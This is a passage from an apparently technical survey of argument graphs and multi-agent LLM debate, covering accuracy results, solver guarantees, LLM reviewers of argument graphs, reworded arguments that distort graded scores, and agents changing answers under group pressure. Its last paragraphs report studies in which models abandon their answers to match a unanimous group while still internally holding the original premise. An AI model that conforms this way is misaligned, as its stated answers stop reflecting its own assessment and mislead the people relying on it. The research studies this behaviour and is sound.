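| A model judging from the full graph and its scores | 75.07% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model alone | 76.99% |
| Graph, with the root's base score from the decision model | 78.41% |

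An older method, which generates generic arguments for and against without reference to the speakers, reached 64.64% at the same depth. The way a system builds the graph therefore matters more than the presence of a graph.

The fixed formula scored 78.41%, against 75.07% for a model that read the same graph, which supports leaving evaluation to a solver. But the graph does worse than a simple vote if it starts from a neutral score. It mostly helps when the decision model is unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, using the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. An agent could save effort by opening a formal dispute only when it is unsure of its first answer.

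### Which guarantees survive

Once the argument graph is fixed, the results from earlier sections still hold. There is exactly one grounded extension, the standard semantics agree if there are no cycles, and anyone with the graph can repeat the calculation and trace the verdict. However, no theorem guarantees that the graph correctly represents what the agents meant.

A few doubtful links between arguments can decide a case. Han and colleagues give an example from a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. Two attacks on the other side's arguments lift the predicted winner's score from 0.4918 to 0.5261, past the threshold of 0.5. Jin and colleagues look for decisive links by deleting each link in turn and recalculating. Any link whose removal changes the verdict is a good place for a person to check the text.

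*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) shows that programs can catch other errors. Bąba and Chudziak took 112 human-annotated argument graphs and inserted defects such as missing fields, references to arguments that don't exist, and cycles of support. A language model acting as reviewer caught at least 93% of each kind of defect in all three of its attempts. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and gave different verdicts on the same graph in 6.2% of cases. Some of the false alarms arose because the model mistook a premise that blocks an argument (an attack) for one that supports it.

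An ordinary program finds all these structural defects in about a millisecond, without false alarms. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks first, then a solver, and using a language model only for what remains, such as checking whether the graph matches the text. The misreading of "They renewed it" would reach that last stage because it produces a well-formed graph.

**Restated arguments.** Proofs that a dialogue terminates rely on agents running out of new moves, but a language model can reword a point indefinitely. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that a turn can repeat a claim without repeating any wording. Designers therefore limit the length of a dialogue, for example to three rounds in ArgRE and 40 turns on the platform of Robinson and colleagues, so it may end with the disagreement unresolved.

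Rewording an argument can also change the verdict. After P has answered that the notice expired, O might say that nobody can cross there today. If the program records this as a new argument and does not link P's answer to it, argument a is out again. With graded strengths, a paraphrase can distort the result even when it adds no information. If a claim has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.6 and an attacker of strength 0.5, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.55. Counting the attacker twice raises the combined attack to 0.75 and lowers the claim's strength to 0.425.

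Jin and colleagues discard arguments whose text is too similar to others in the graph. But such a filter may discard "the notice has not expired" because it is nearly identical to "the notice has expired", even though it is the argument that decides the parcel dispute. People don't always agree on what counts as a repetition either. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), two annotators sorted 100 pairs of arguments into four degrees of overlap. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.80 when they only had to say whether the overlap was substantial.

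**Agreement by conforming.** A protocol treats a concession the same way whether an argument prompted it or the agent merely followed the others. The example in *ArgRE* depends on a concession, because the efficiency agent's acceptance defeats its own earlier objection. On the platform of Robinson and colleagues, language models took the top nine places when readers judged persuasiveness, but people took five of the top ten when the protocol decided the winner. The protocol's ranking depends partly on how readily each debater concedes.

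*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the reasons agents change their answers. Five GPT-4o agents answered exam questions independently. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent reconsidered under three conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning. In more than a third of the 5,200 cases, the agent did not keep its answer when reconsidering alone. Counting every change after a debate as persuasion would therefore exaggerate the effect of the arguments.

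An agent that follows the majority may not have changed its beliefs. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had given up their answers to join a unanimous group, and found that all four still represented the premise behind their original answer. It also found that hiding its earlier answer from Qwen3.5-4B raised the share of cases in which the model switched to the group's answer from 8% to 89%. A commitment store that each agent can read would keep its earlier answer visible, but would also make a wrong answer harder to give up. Having agents write their arguments before they see anyone else's, as in MArgE, avoids the pressure to conform, but then no agent can reply to an objection that only another agent has thought of.
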